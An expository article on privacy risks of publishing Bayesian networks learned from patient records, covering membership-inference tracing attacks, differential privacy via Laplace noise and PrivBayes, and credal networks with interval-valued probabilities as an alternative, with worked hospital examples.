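# Credal networks as an alternative to noisy releases: interval-valued parameters, guaranteed bounds and "I don't know" answers

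## Bayesian networks, published models and tracing attacks

A Bayesian network is a statistical model of several variables, made up of a directed graph without cycles and a set of probability tables. Each variable is a node in the graph, and arrows run from a variable to the ones that depend on it directly. Each table gives the probabilities of one variable given its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. Doctors, geneticists and economists use such networks partly because people can read them. Anyone who has both the graph and the tables can compute the probability of a disease given some symptoms, or of any other combination of the variables.

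The probabilities in the tables are often learned from private records about people. Publishing the network reveals something about those records, sometimes enough for an outsider to work out that a particular person was among them. The usual protection is to add random noise to the probabilities before publication. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (Rocchi, Stella and de Campos, 2025) proposes publishing intervals that contain the probabilities instead, which turns the model into a credal network. Whether that is a good trade depends first on how much an unprotected network reveals.

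### From counts to a network

Suppose a hospital has recorded, for each of 200 patients, whether the patient has a certain disease and whether a test for it came back positive.

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Healthy | 17 | 153 | 170 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The natural network here has two nodes and one arrow, disease → test. Disease has no parents, so its table holds a single distribution. The test has one parent with two possible values, so its table holds two distributions, one for ill patients and one for healthy ones. The hospital fills the tables by counting:

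- P(disease) = 30/200 = 0.15
- P(positive | disease) = 27/30 = 0.9
- P(positive | healthy) = 17/170 = 0.1

These relative frequencies are the maximum likelihood estimates, meaning that no other numbers in the tables would make the 200 observed records more probable. We call them training estimates. They can differ from the population probabilities, which are the unknown probabilities in the population the 200 patients came from. If 12% of that population has the disease but 15% of the hospital's 200 patients do, the hospital will publish 15%. Most users of the model will not notice or care about the difference, but a tracing attack depends entirely on it.

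The tables together define one joint distribution over all the variables, by multiplication:

P(X₁, …, Xₘ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₘ | parents of Xₘ)

For an ill patient with a positive test this gives 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, which is 27/200 again. With only two nodes and an arrow between them, the products reproduce the four cells of the table. Larger networks leave arrows out, and each missing arrow is an assumption of independence. Given its parents, a variable does not depend on any other variable that is not its descendant. Ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations of values, but under these assumptions 80 numbers are enough to describe the whole distribution if no variable has more than three parents.

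A user can query the network in any direction. For example, a doctor who sees a positive test wants P(disease | positive). The network gives 0.135 for "ill and positive" and 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 for "healthy and positive", so the answer is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.085) = 0.614. Counting directly gives the same result, since 27 of the 44 patients who tested positive are ill. Although the test detects nine in ten ill patients, a patient who tests positive still has an almost 39% chance of being healthy, because there are so many more healthy people than ill ones.

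### Why hospitals share models and not records

A single hospital often has too few patients, and they are not typical of patients elsewhere. Pooling data would help with both problems, but as Rocchi and colleagues note, strict privacy rules often forbid institutions to exchange individual records. With federated learning, each centre instead learns a network from its own data and sends only the network to an aggregator, which builds a common model. Similarly, an institution that publishes a network for outside researchers releases the probability tables but keeps the records.

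Health Data Insight's *Synthetic data generation method* describes a real release of this kind. The organisation finds which patient characteristics are related in English cancer registry data and aggregates the records into tables, each based on at least 50 patients. It then draws artificial patients from the tables to give researchers data that resembles the registry. It published the tables along with the first version of the synthetic data, and it calls them anonymous and safe to release.

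Publishing many statistics about a group can expose its members, even though a single number computed from fifty people can hardly expose any one of them. Geneticists discovered this in 2008. Until then, they had freely published how common each of many genetic variants was among a study's participants. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, tested whether a person's genotype was closer at each marker to the frequencies in a mixture of many people's DNA or to those in a reference population. One marker reveals almost nothing, but the small shifts summed over hundreds of thousands of markers identified people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a laboratory mixture. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by restricting access to such frequencies.

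Knowing that someone was in a dataset can reveal sensitive information about them. Dwork, Smith and colleagues give the standard case in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, where everyone in the dataset has a specific diagnosis, so identifying a member reveals their diagnosis. In the running example, membership reveals only that someone took this test at this hospital, but if the network were learned from the records of an oncology ward, membership would reveal that they had cancer.

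### What a tracing attacker holds and does

A tracing attack, also called membership inference, tests whether a given person's record was in the training data. The attacker needs the released model (graph and tables), the target's own record with a value for every variable in the network, and a reference sample of other people's records from the same population. The attacker therefore already knows the target's test results, for example, and wants to find out whether the model was trained on them. Rocchi and colleagues suggest that the reference sample could come from a public clinical registry, or from the customer files of an insurance company that wants to know whom a rival insures.

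With the reference sample the attacker fills in the same graph a second time. That gives two versions of the network, and the test compares how probable each of them makes the target's record x:

L(x) = log [ P(x | training estimates) / P(x | reference estimates) ]

Ideally the denominator would use the population probabilities, but these are unknown, so estimates from the reference sample are used instead. The comparison works because each member of the training data shifted the training estimates slightly towards their own record. Members therefore fit the published network slightly better than they fit the population, while outsiders on average fit the network slightly worse than they fit the population.

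Suppose the registry yields P(disease) = 0.12, P(positive | disease) = 0.85 and P(positive | healthy) = 0.12. These figures are invented, but they differ from the hospital's by about as much as chance alone would produce with 200 patients. There are only four possible records:

| Record | Published network | Registry | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 0.135 | 0.102 | +0.280 |
| Ill, negative | 0.015 | 0.018 | −0.182 |
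| Healthy, positive | 0.085 | 0.106 | −0.217 |
| Healthy, negative | 0.765 | 0.774 | −0.012 |

The attacker now chooses an error rate α, the share of outsiders they are willing to mistake for members, and sets a threshold for L that only this share of outsiders exceeds. The power β is the share of real members above the threshold. Here only ill patients with a positive test have a positive L. Naming all of them as members would include 13.5% of the real members, but also 10.2% of outsiders. To keep α at 0.05, the attacker has to name only about half of these patients, picked at random, which identifies 6.6% of the members. Someone who named one person in twenty at random, without seeing the model, would identify 5%, so the published network raises the attacker's power by 1.6 percentage points.

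### How power grows with the size of the model

It would be tedious to repeat this for every network, and a hospital would like to know the risk before it publishes anything. Murakonda, Shokri and Theodorakopoulos (2019), in *Quantifying the Privacy Risks of Learning High-Dimensional Graphical Models*, derived an approximation that needs only the graph and the number of records:

z_α + z_(1−β) ≈ √(C/n)

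Here n is the number of training records, C is the number of free parameters, and z_s is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability s. A variable with k values has k − 1 free parameters for each combination of its parents' values. The running example has one parameter for the disease and two for the test, so C = 3. Solving for the power gives β ≈ Φ(√(C/n) − z_α), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

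Because the joint distribution is a product, L is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term uses only the parameters that match the parents' values in the target's record. Take one parameter whose parent combination occurs with probability p. The hospital estimated it from about np records, so its error adds on average 1/(2np) to the L of a member whose record uses it, and a randomly chosen member's record does so with probability p. The p cancels, so each parameter contributes 1/(2n) on average, because parameters for rarer combinations are estimated less accurately but used by fewer records. For outsiders the contribution is −1/(2n), and in both groups each parameter adds 1/n to the variance. The estimation errors of different parameters are independent, so the contributions add up, and L has mean C/(2n) for members, −C/(2n) for outsiders, and variance C/n for both. (Murakonda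 and colleagues invert the ratio, which only swaps the signs.) If both distributions are bell curves, their centres are √(C/n) standard deviations apart, and that distance determines every combination of α and β.

Calculated from the table above and weighted by how often each record occurs, the average of L is +0.0073 among the hospital's patients and −0.0071 in the registry's population. These averages are close to the ±3/400, or ±0.0075, that the formula predicts.

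At α = 0.05, z_α is 1.645. For the running example, √(3/200) = 0.122 and the power is Φ(−1.522), about 6%. For a network with 2,000 free parameters and 1,250 records, √(2,000/1,250) = 1.265 and the power is Φ(−0.380), so the attacker detects about 35% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of outsiders. The probability that a flagged person is a member depends on how many outsiders the attacker tests. If the attacker tests all 1,250 members and 100,000 other people, the test flags about 440 members and 5,000 outsiders, and the probability that a flagged person is a member is only 8%, up from 1.2% before the test. It would be much higher for an attacker who started with a short list of suspected members.

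Only the ratio of C to n matters, which fits an earlier result in genetics. In *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, Visscher and Hill (2009) found the same relation for m independent genetic markers and N people, which is equivalent to a network with no arrows. By their figures, 80% power at α = 0.05 requires about six markers per person in the sample. With fifty markers per person, such as 50,000 markers and 1,000 people, the attacker reaches 99% power with an error rate of one in a million.

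### When the approximation holds

Murakonda and colleagues assume that the hospital learned each released parameter from enough records for the central limit theorem to apply, and that no parameter is close to 0 or 1. They argue that a sensible publisher would release only such parameters, and cite the cancer registry's minimum of 50 patients as an example. The running example falls below that minimum, since P(positive | disease) is based on 30 patients. Its L also has only four possible values, so the distribution of L is far from a bell curve. The example's 6% is therefore rough, though the direct count was close to it.

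The 50-patient rule is meant to protect patients, but here it also helps to guarantee that the attack works as calculated. It does give some protection, because it limits C. If all variables are yes/no and every parent combination must cover 50 records, no variable can have more than n/50 combinations, so a network of m variables has a C/n of at most m/50. At α = 0.05, this keeps the attack's power below about 16% for 20 variables, but only below 41% for 100.

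The formula also assumes an attacker who knows the population well. Visscher and Hill showed that a limited reference sample reduces the squared separation between members and outsiders. With N training records and N* reference records, the squared separation is multiplied by N*/(N + N*), so a reference sample as large as the training data halves it. If the same factor applies to networks with arrows, which seems likely, an attacker with 2,500 reference records against the 1,250-record network has a power of about 27% instead of 35%. A reference sample from a different population is worse than a small one, because it makes outsiders look like members and raises the attacker's real error rate above the one they chose.

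Murakonda and colleagues tested the approximation on three kinds of data, comparing networks without arrows to networks with up to three parents per variable. They measured the attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member above a random outsider, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Data | n | C without arrows | AUC measured (predicted) | C with up to three parents | AUC measured (predicted) |
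|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location check-ins | 3,000 | 446 | 0.593 (0.607) | 1,905 | 0.700 (0.713) |
| Purchases | 3,000 | 600 | 0.570 (0.624) | 3,431 | 0.754 (0.775) |
| Genomes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.673 (0.760) | 4,323 | 0.906 (0.929) |

The arrows make a large difference. A model that captures more of the dependencies in the data is a better model, but it also leaks more. The predictions are most accurate for the networks with arrows. Without arrows, the model misses real dependencies, so the estimation errors become correlated and the attacker has less independent evidence than C suggests. However, the location and genome datasets were too small, so the experimenters enlarged them with artificial records drawn from a network with up to three parents per variable. This almost guaranteed that the richer model had the right form for those two datasets. The purchase data did not need to be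 enlarged, and the predictions fit it nearly as well.

Murakonda and colleagues probably overstate their result when they call it a tight upper bound on any attack, although all the predictions in the table lie above the measurements. Rocchi and colleagues ran the attack on randomly generated networks of 10 to 50 variables, with 1,250 training records and 2,500 reference records out of a population of 5,000. The measured power followed the formula in most of their settings, but they caution that the formula may not give a true upper bound.

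The claimed bound relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which no test with the same error rate has more power than the likelihood ratio test. Oakley, Stites and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Approach to Membership Inference for Statistical Release*, point out that this holds only if the attacker computes the likelihoods exactly, and that in practice attackers often treat the variables as independent. They study a different setting, in which the data owner publishes only the average of each variable and the attacker knows the population's dependency structure as a Bayesian network. Using that structure raised the attack's AUC from 0.652 to 0.763 on Asia, a standard benchmark network with eight variables. It helped on four of the five benchmarks and made practically no difference on the fifth. Their attacker had to get the structure from elsewhere, for instance by learning it from similar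 data, whereas a hospital that publishes a Bayesian network supplies a graph along with the tables.

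## What adding noise does to a published network

A tracing attack relies on the small shift each member's record causes in the training estimates. If the hospital adds enough random noise to its counts before publication, an attacker can no longer tell one person's shift from the noise. Differential privacy is the standard way to work out how much noise is enough.

### Differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

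Let M be a procedure, partly random, that turns a dataset into something the hospital can publish, such as a table of noisy counts. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one person's record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S)

The inequality also holds after swapping the two datasets, so it limits the ratio in both directions. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so any result is at most about 10.5% more likely with a patient's record than without it. At ε = 3, the factor is about 20, and the patient has far less protection.

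As Barak, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2007) explain in *Privacy, Accuracy, and Consistency Too*, the guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows because the definition compares a release that uses the patient's record with one that does not. The attacker can still learn from the release. If the network shows that most people with a positive test are ill, the attacker learns something about everyone with a positive test, including people who were never in the data.

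The Laplace mechanism achieves ε-differential privacy by adding independent noise to each count. The noise z has density (1/2b) × exp(−|z|/b), which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale b is the average size of the noise, and the mechanism sets it to the sensitivity divided by ε. The sensitivity is the most that one person's record can change the counts, summed over all cells. Adding a patient to the dataset raises one of the four cells by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the sensitivity is 1 and the scale is 1/ε.

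This suffices. A cell with true count c yields the published value t with density (ε/2) × exp(−ε|t − c|). If the true count is c + 1 instead, the distance between t and the count changes by at most 1, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The other three cells have the same counts in both datasets, so their densities cancel, and the ratio for the whole table is also at most e^ε.

Some versions of the definition, including the one Barak and colleagues use, compare datasets in which one record has been changed rather than added or removed. One cell then loses a patient and another gains one, so the sensitivity is 2 and the noise has to be twice as large. Unlike the add-or-remove version, which the running example uses, this version does not hide the number of records.

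### The example at ε = 0.1

With ε = 0.1 the scale is 10. Suppose the noise, rounded to whole numbers, comes out as follows.

| Cell | True count | Noise | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 27 | −9 | 18 |
| Ill, negative | 3 | +6 | 9 |
| Healthy, positive | 17 | +11 | 28 |
| Healthy, negative | 153 | −4 | 149 |

The hospital fills the network's tables from the noisy counts, which add up to 204.

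| | Training estimate | Noisy network |
|---|---|---|
| P(disease) | 0.150 | 0.132 |
| P(positive \| disease) | 0.900 | 0.667 |
| P(positive \| healthy) | 0.100 | 0.158 |
| P(disease \| positive) | 0.614 | 18/46 = 0.391 |

A doctor who uses the noisy network will think that a patient with a positive test is probably healthy, when the hospital's own data suggest that the patient probably has the disease. The four noise values have an average size of 7.5, less than the expected 10, so this was not an unlucky draw. By a rough linear approximation, the error in P(disease | positive) has a standard deviation of 0.23, about three times the sampling error of a proportion estimated from 44 patients.

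A reader cannot see the error in the published tables. Every entry is an ordinary probability, every distribution sums to 1, and a test that detects two thirds of ill patients is believable. Rocchi and colleagues' main complaint about noisy networks is that the noise can be large and still go unnoticed. They have not yet measured how much the noise reduces accuracy, and describe a comparison of the accuracy and calibration of noisy and credal networks as ongoing work.

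Noise distorts the results from a small dataset much more than those from a large one, because the scale of the noise doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If the hospital had 20,000 patients in the same proportions, the same four noise values would move P(disease | positive) only from 0.614 to 0.611.

The amount of noise also depends on the number of tables. In the example, a single table of four counts is enough to calculate all the network's parameters, but in a larger network each variable needs its own table, and every patient appears once in each. The privacy losses add up, so if a hospital publishes 20 tables and divides a total ε of 0.1 evenly among them, each table gets an ε of only 0.005. The scale of the noise is then 200 per cell.

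### Negative counts and tables that disagree

Laplace noise can make a small count negative. At scale 10, the count in the cell with 3 patients falls below zero in 37% of releases, and at least one of the four counts does in 45%. Barak and colleagues do not object in principle to negative counts, but they note that other software may be designed for whole numbers from zero upwards.

The simplest repair is to replace negative counts with zero, but this can also distort the network. If the noise on the second cell had been −8, its count would have been −5 and the repair would have made it 0. P(positive | disease) would then be 18/18, meaning that the test never misses an ill patient, although it missed 3 of the hospital's 30. The repair also inflates small cells on average, because it limits the negative errors but not the positive ones. Over many releases, the cell with 3 patients would average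 6.7.

After zeroing, the hospital has to rescale the counts into probabilities by dividing them by the noisy total, such as the 204 above. It cannot use the true number of patients because that number is itself private under the add-or-remove definition.

Tables with separate noise also contradict each other. Suppose the hospital had published a separate noisy count of 36 ill patients, while the four-cell table implies 18 + 9 = 27. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks*, Bao, Xiao and colleagues (2021) reconcile such tables with a weighted average. If all the counts carry noise of the same scale, the sum of two noisy cells has twice the variance of the single count, so it gets half the weight, and the weighted average is (2 × 36 + 27)/3 = 33. The four-cell table needs 6 more ill patients to match, so 3 are added to each of the two cells, giving 21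 and 12.

Barak and colleagues avoid the contradictions by adding the noise to the table's Fourier coefficients, which are sums over all patients with plus or minus signs. Two yes/no variables have four coefficients, up to scaling: the total, the ill minus the healthy, the positive tests minus the negative ones, and the patients whose test was right minus those whose test was wrong. All published tables come from the same noisy coefficients, so they agree. A linear program then finds the table without negative entries whose coefficients are closest to the noisy ones, and rounding makes the entries whole numbers. The true table has no negative entries either, so the solution's coefficients are at least as close to the noisy ones as the true table's are. Apart from the rounding, the repair therefore adds no more error than the noise did.

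None of these repairs weakens the privacy guarantee, because they use only the noisy numbers, not the records. Barak and colleagues also prove a limit on the total error that holds with any chosen probability and does not depend on the number of records. This works very well for a census, but in the running example, which has a table of 200 patients, the limit at ε = 0.1 and 95% probability is about 5,600 patients.

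Barak and colleagues mention a trial in which users who noticed contradictions between tables began to doubt the data. Users of a Bayesian network would have no such contradictions to warn them, because the network defines a valid joint distribution once every distribution in its tables sums to 1, however badly the counts behind it disagreed.

### How PrivBayes builds a private network

So far we have taken the graph as given. If the hospital learns the graph from the same records, the choice of arrows can also leak information. PrivBayes, the best-known private method for Bayesian networks, protects both the graph and the tables. Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues (2014) designed it to produce artificial records, with the noisy network as an intermediate step.

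Networks are used because noise overwhelms large tables. If 200 patients are spread over the 1,024 combinations of ten yes/no variables, each cell holds an average of 0.2 patients, while the noise has an average size of 10. A table for one variable and two parents has only eight cells, with an average of 25 patients each. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, places PrivBayes between methods that ignore most correlations and methods that try to represent the whole distribution and risk losing it in the noise. The survey notes that PrivBayes remains a popular baseline.

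The version that Bao and colleagues entered in a 2018 competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, works in these steps:

1. It scores every pair of variables by how strongly they depend on each other and adds noise to each score.
2. It builds the graph greedily from the noisy scores, giving each variable the parents with the highest scores, and limits the size of each table so that the counts stay well above the noise.
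3. It counts the records for each variable together with its parents, adds noise, sets negative values to zero and rescales.
4. It draws artificial records from the resulting network.

Bao and colleagues use a score equal to the number of records times the total variation distance between the observed joint distribution and the one that independence would give. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the running example, the hospital has 27 ill patients with a positive test, while independence would predict 6.6, and the score is 200 × 0.204 = 40.8. One record can change this score by at most 2. Mutual information, the standard measure of dependence, is less suitable because one record can change it too much compared with its range.

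Steps 2 and 4 use none of the privacy budget, ε, because they work only with noisy numbers. The publisher has to divide ε between the graph and the tables, and *Faking feature importance* (2022) lists this division and the maximum number of parents as the two main settings of PrivBayes. Bao and colleagues allocated 80% of the budget to the tables. The rest had to cover the number of records and the scores, and a dataset with 98 variables needs 4,753 scores.

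They tested the method on 662,000 census records from Colorado with those 98 variables, at values of ε from 0.5 to 4. Accuracy improved with ε. The artificial data reproduced the distributions of three variables at a time well, but did less well on a test of how many records met conditions on a third of the variables at once. Making the tables consistent hardly changed these two results. On a third test, about income and gender, the inconsistent tables did better at small ε. The repair seems to matter mainly because it makes the tables usable, and much less because it improves accuracy.

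These results provide little evidence about a hospital with a few hundred patients. Bao and colleagues also used Gaussian noise and a weaker guarantee, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which allows the probabilities to exceed the usual limit by a small amount δ, here one in a billion.

### What a user can work out from known noise

Users who know how the hospital added the noise can calculate bounds on a query that hold with a probability they choose, because Laplace noise exceeds t in size with probability exp(−tε). Rocchi and colleagues write that provably correct bounds are impossible after adding noise, which is true for users who take the published probabilities at face value.

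The noisy counts of patients with a positive test are 18 ill and 28 healthy, which gives an estimate of 0.391 for P(disease | positive). At ε = 0.1, both counts are within 37 of the true counts with 95% probability. The true counts are then between 0 and 55 for ill patients and between 0 and 65 for healthy ones, so the probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1. With 50% probability, both counts are within 12.3 of the true counts, and the bounds are 0.12 and 0.66, which contain the training estimate of 0.614. For the hospital with 20,000 patients, the 95% bounds are 0.603 and 0.620. Knowing the noise distribution therefore lets users bound the error, but when the noise is as large as the counts, as in the small table, the bounds show only that the estimate means very little.

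The calculation needs more than the network, because nobody can recover the noisy counts from 0.132, 0.667 and 0.158 without the noisy total of 204. The hospital would have to publish the noisy counts along with ε and the type of noise. Ideally it would publish the counts from before any repair, since zeroing and reconciling change the distribution of the errors in complicated ways. Bailie and Gong (2023), in *Differential Privacy*, argue that a publisher can and should disclose everything about the procedure except the data and the random draws, but note that publishers often disclose less.

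Rocchi and colleagues are right in one narrower sense. Laplace noise has no maximum size, so no useful bound holds with certainty. Any other ε-differentially private release has the same limitation, because a result that is possible with one dataset must be possible with every dataset that a series of single-record changes can reach. (It follows that an interval certain to contain the training estimate cannot satisfy ε-differential privacy, unless it excludes nothing.)

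The bounds above also apply only to the training estimate. As Karwa and Vadhan (2017) point out in *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals*, anyone who wants the population probability must also allow for sampling error. With 20,000 patients, sampling error adds about ±0.014 at 95%, more than the ±0.008 from the noise. Combining the two properly is difficult. In *PRECISE*, Zhou and Liu (2025) found that existing methods often gave intervals that were impractically wide or missed the true value too often, while their own Bayesian method reached the intended coverage with much narrower intervals. *Interval Estimation for Binomial Proportions Under Differential Privacy* (2025) deals with the simplest case, a single proportion such as the hospital's 15%.

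A Bayesian user can in principle handle everything at once. For parameters θ and a published result t, the likelihood is

p(t | θ) = Σₓ p(t | x) × P(x | θ)

The sum runs over every dataset x that the hospital might have had. The first factor comes from the known noise and the second from the statistical model. Multiplying by a prior and rescaling gives an ordinary posterior distribution. A computer can do this easily for four counts, but a large network often has too many possible datasets for it to be feasible.

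### Differential privacy as an interval of measures

Bailie and Gong asked what a user can conclude from knowing only ε, without these details. They restated differential privacy using imprecise probability, the theory of sets of probability distributions from which credal networks also come. A measure assigns each set of outcomes a non-negative number, as a probability does, but the total need not be 1. Given a lower measure L and an upper measure U, the interval of measures between them contains every measure μ with L(S) ≤ μ(S) ≤ U(S) for every set S.

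Let Pₓ be the distribution of what the hospital publishes when its dataset is x. Bailie and Gong prove that a procedure is ε-differentially private exactly when, for any two datasets x and x′ that are d records apart, Pₓ′ lies in the interval from e^(−dε) × Pₓ to e^(dε) × Pₓ. At ε = 0.1, the factors are 0.905 and 1.105 for datasets one record apart, and 0.37 and 2.72 for datasets ten records apart. The extended version, *General Inferential Limits Under Differential and Pufferfish Privacy* (Bailie and Gong, 2024), adds that the probability distributions inside such an interval form a convex set.

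The limits have to apply to ratios of probabilities. Suppose a hospital published the full record of one patient, picked at random from 200. That patient would be exposed, even though changing any one record would alter the distribution of the output by a total variation distance of at most 1/200. A limit on ratios rules this out, because any result that is possible with a patient's record must also be possible without it.

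From the interval Bailie and Gong derive a limit on any statistical test. A test with error rate α has a power of at most

α × e^(dε)

where d is now the largest distance between a dataset that fits one hypothesis and a dataset that fits the other. A tracing attacker who knows all the other records wants to tell apart two datasets that differ by one record, so d = 1. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 the attacker's power is at most 5.5%, whatever the size of the network. Without noise, the attack on the running example reached 6.6%, and the formula for the network with 2,000 parameters and 1,250 records gave 35%. At ε = 1 the limit is 13.6%, and at ε = 3 it reaches 100% and excludes nothing.

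The same inequality applies to a researcher who tests a hypothesis about the population. Bailie and Gong stress that limiting the attacker always limits the researcher too, but the two limits differ greatly in size. If the definition counts changes to single records, two datasets of 200 patients can be up to 200 changes apart, so d = 200. At ε = 0.1 the factor is e^20, or nearly 500 million, so the researcher's limit has no practical effect. At ε = 0.01 the factor is e^2, and a test with a 5% error rate can have at most 37% power, however the publisher designs the noise.

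Beliefs are limited in a similar way. A Bayesian's posterior probability for any hypothesis is between e^(−dε) and e^(dε) times the prior probability. If an attacker who knows everyone else's records starts with a 1.2% probability that a certain person is in the data, a release at ε = 0.1 can raise it to at most 1.3%. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) studies this ratio for the version of differential privacy in which one record changes.

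Bailie and Gong show that nobody can tighten these limits without further assumptions about the noise, the model or the prior. But the limits are usually much too wide for a user who knows the noise. In one of their examples, a publisher restricts a single count to the range from 0 to 6 and adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 8.5, which gives ε = 1. The general limits let the posterior density differ from the prior by a factor of up to 2.7 in either direction. Bailie and Gong simulated ten releases, and the exact posteriors all stayed close to the prior, generally far inside the limits. They conclude that users should calculate the exact posterior when they can, and use the general limits when the publisher has not disclosed the procedure or the calculation is too hard.

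## From single probabilities to sets: what a credal network is

The tables of a noisy network don't show how far each number is from the training estimate. A credal network keeps the graph of the Bayesian network but replaces the single probabilities with intervals or more general sets. In the running example, the hospital could publish the right-hand column of this table.

| | Training estimate | Published interval |
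|---|---|---|
| P(disease) | 0.150 | 0.149 to 0.158 |
| P(positive \| disease) | 0.900 | 0.844 to 0.906 |
| P(positive \| healthy) | 0.100 | 0.099 to 0.110 |

These intervals come from the imprecise Dirichlet model, a rule for turning counts into intervals, with its width parameter S set to 2. Most queries combine several intervals, so to answer them a user has to know which joint distributions the intervals allow.

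### Credal sets and their extreme points

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions over one or more variables. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, and closed if it includes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds an ordinary probability distribution.

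The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it does not happen. For example, if the probability of disease is between 0.149 and 0.158, the probability of being healthy is between 0.842 and 0.851.

The extreme points of a credal set are its corners, the distributions that are not averages of other distributions in the set. Like most work on credal networks, *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) assumes that every credal set has finitely many corners. Every other distribution in the set is then an average of the corners. If two distributions give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, any average of them gives it a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. An event's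 lower and upper probabilities therefore occur at corners, and a user can find both by checking every corner.

For a yes/no variable, one number determines the whole distribution, so a credal set is a single interval with two corners. The hospital's set for the disease has corners (0.149, 0.851) and (0.158, 0.842).

Variables with three or more values allow more complicated sets. In their tutorial *Credal Networks*, Cozman and Mauá (2020) give an example with three probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that add up to 1 and satisfy these constraints:

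- p₁ ≥ p₃
- 2p₁ ≥ p₂
- p₁ ≤ 2/3
- 1/6 ≤ p₃ ≤ 1/3

All of these are linear inequalities. The first two lines compare one probability with another, and the last line is an interval, which is a pair of linear inequalities on a single probability. The set is a polygon with five corners: (5/18, 5/9, 1/6), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (2/3, 0, 1/3) and (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

The smallest and largest values at the corners give an interval for each probability: 1/4 to 2/3 for p₁, 0 to 5/9 for p₂ and 1/6 to 1/3 for p₃. But these intervals describe a larger set than the original. The distribution (1/4, 5/12, 1/3) satisfies all three intervals, although it breaks the rule that p₁ must be at least p₃. If a publisher released only the intervals, bounds calculated from them would still be valid, because the intervals include every distribution in the original set. But the bounds could be wider than necessary.

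A publisher can describe a credal set by its constraints or by its corners. Converting one description into the other can produce an exponentially longer one, according to the review *Thirty years of credal networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2020). Some algorithms need the constraints and others need the corners, so the choice matters for variables with many values.

### From local sets to a joint set

In a credal network, each variable has one credal set for every combination of its parents' values. The running example has three credal sets, one for the disease, one for the test in ill patients and one for the test in healthy patients. These are called local credal sets because each concerns a single variable.

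The local sets are separately specified if choosing a distribution from one never restricts the choice from another. In the hospital's release, someone who picks 0.85 for P(positive | disease) can still pick any value from 0.099 to 0.110 for P(positive | healthy). *Credal networks* (de Campos and Cozman, 2008), a summer-school course, gives examples of constraints that break this rule, including one that requires an event to be at least as probable with a certain parent value as without it. A hospital would impose such a constraint if it published very wide intervals for the test and added that ill patients test positive at least as often as healthy ones.

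A hospital could also publish a list of complete tables for the test. If it offered the pair (0.844, 0.099) and the pair (0.906, 0.110), users could not combine 0.844 with 0.110. Da Rocha and Cozman call this an extensive specification in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013). They show that it can have odd effects, such as making two variables independent by one reasonable definition and dependent by another. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) also prefers separate sets, partly because links between the sets cause problems with conditional independence. Rocchi and colleagues use separately specified sets throughout.

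The strong extension combines the local sets into one joint credal set, in three steps:

1. Pick one distribution from each local credal set. This fills in all the tables and gives an ordinary Bayesian network.
2. Multiply the entries, as in any Bayesian network, to get a joint distribution.
3. Collect the joint distributions from all possible picks, and add every weighted average of them.

In symbols, the strong extension is the convex hull of

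{ P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₘ | parents of Xₘ) }

where each factor ranges over its local credal set. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it. The products alone, before any averaging, form what Mauá and Cozman call the complete extension.

Picking the lower end of each interval in the running example gives "ill and positive" a probability of 0.149 × 0.844, or about 0.125. The upper ends give about 0.144. The training estimate, 0.135, must lie between these values because the hospital's unprotected network is one of the networks the intervals allow.

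### Counting the combinations

Cozman and Mauá's tutorial has a small network that is convenient for counting. The network has three yes/no variables, X, Y and Z, and one arrow, from Y to Z.

| Probability | Value or interval | Corners |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1) | 1/10 to 1/3 | 2 |
| P(Y = 1) | 4/5 | 1 |
| P(Z = 1 \| Y = 0) | 2/5 to 3/5 | 2 |
| P(Z = 1 \| Y = 1) | 7/10 to 9/10 | 2 |

There are 2 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to pick a corner from each local set, so the strong extension is the convex hull of eight joint distributions. Mauá and Cozman prove that every such combination is a corner of the strong extension, so all eight are needed to define it.

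Each additional interval doubles the number of combinations. The running example has three intervals, so it has eight combinations. A chain of four yes/no variables, with an interval for every probability, has seven intervals and 128 combinations. A network of ten yes/no variables, with as many arrows as a limit of three parents per variable allows, has 63 intervals and about 9 × 10¹⁸ combinations. A computer that checked a billion per second would take almost 300 years.

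The number grows even faster when variables have more than two values. Da Rocha and Cozman describe a network of four three-valued variables, one of which is the child of the other three. The child needs a credal set for each of the 27 combinations of its parents' values, and each parent needs one set, for a total of 30. If each set has three corners, there are 3³⁰ combinations, or about 206 trillion. Any practical method for finding exact bounds on a query therefore has to search the strong extension without listing all its corners.

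### Several meanings of independence

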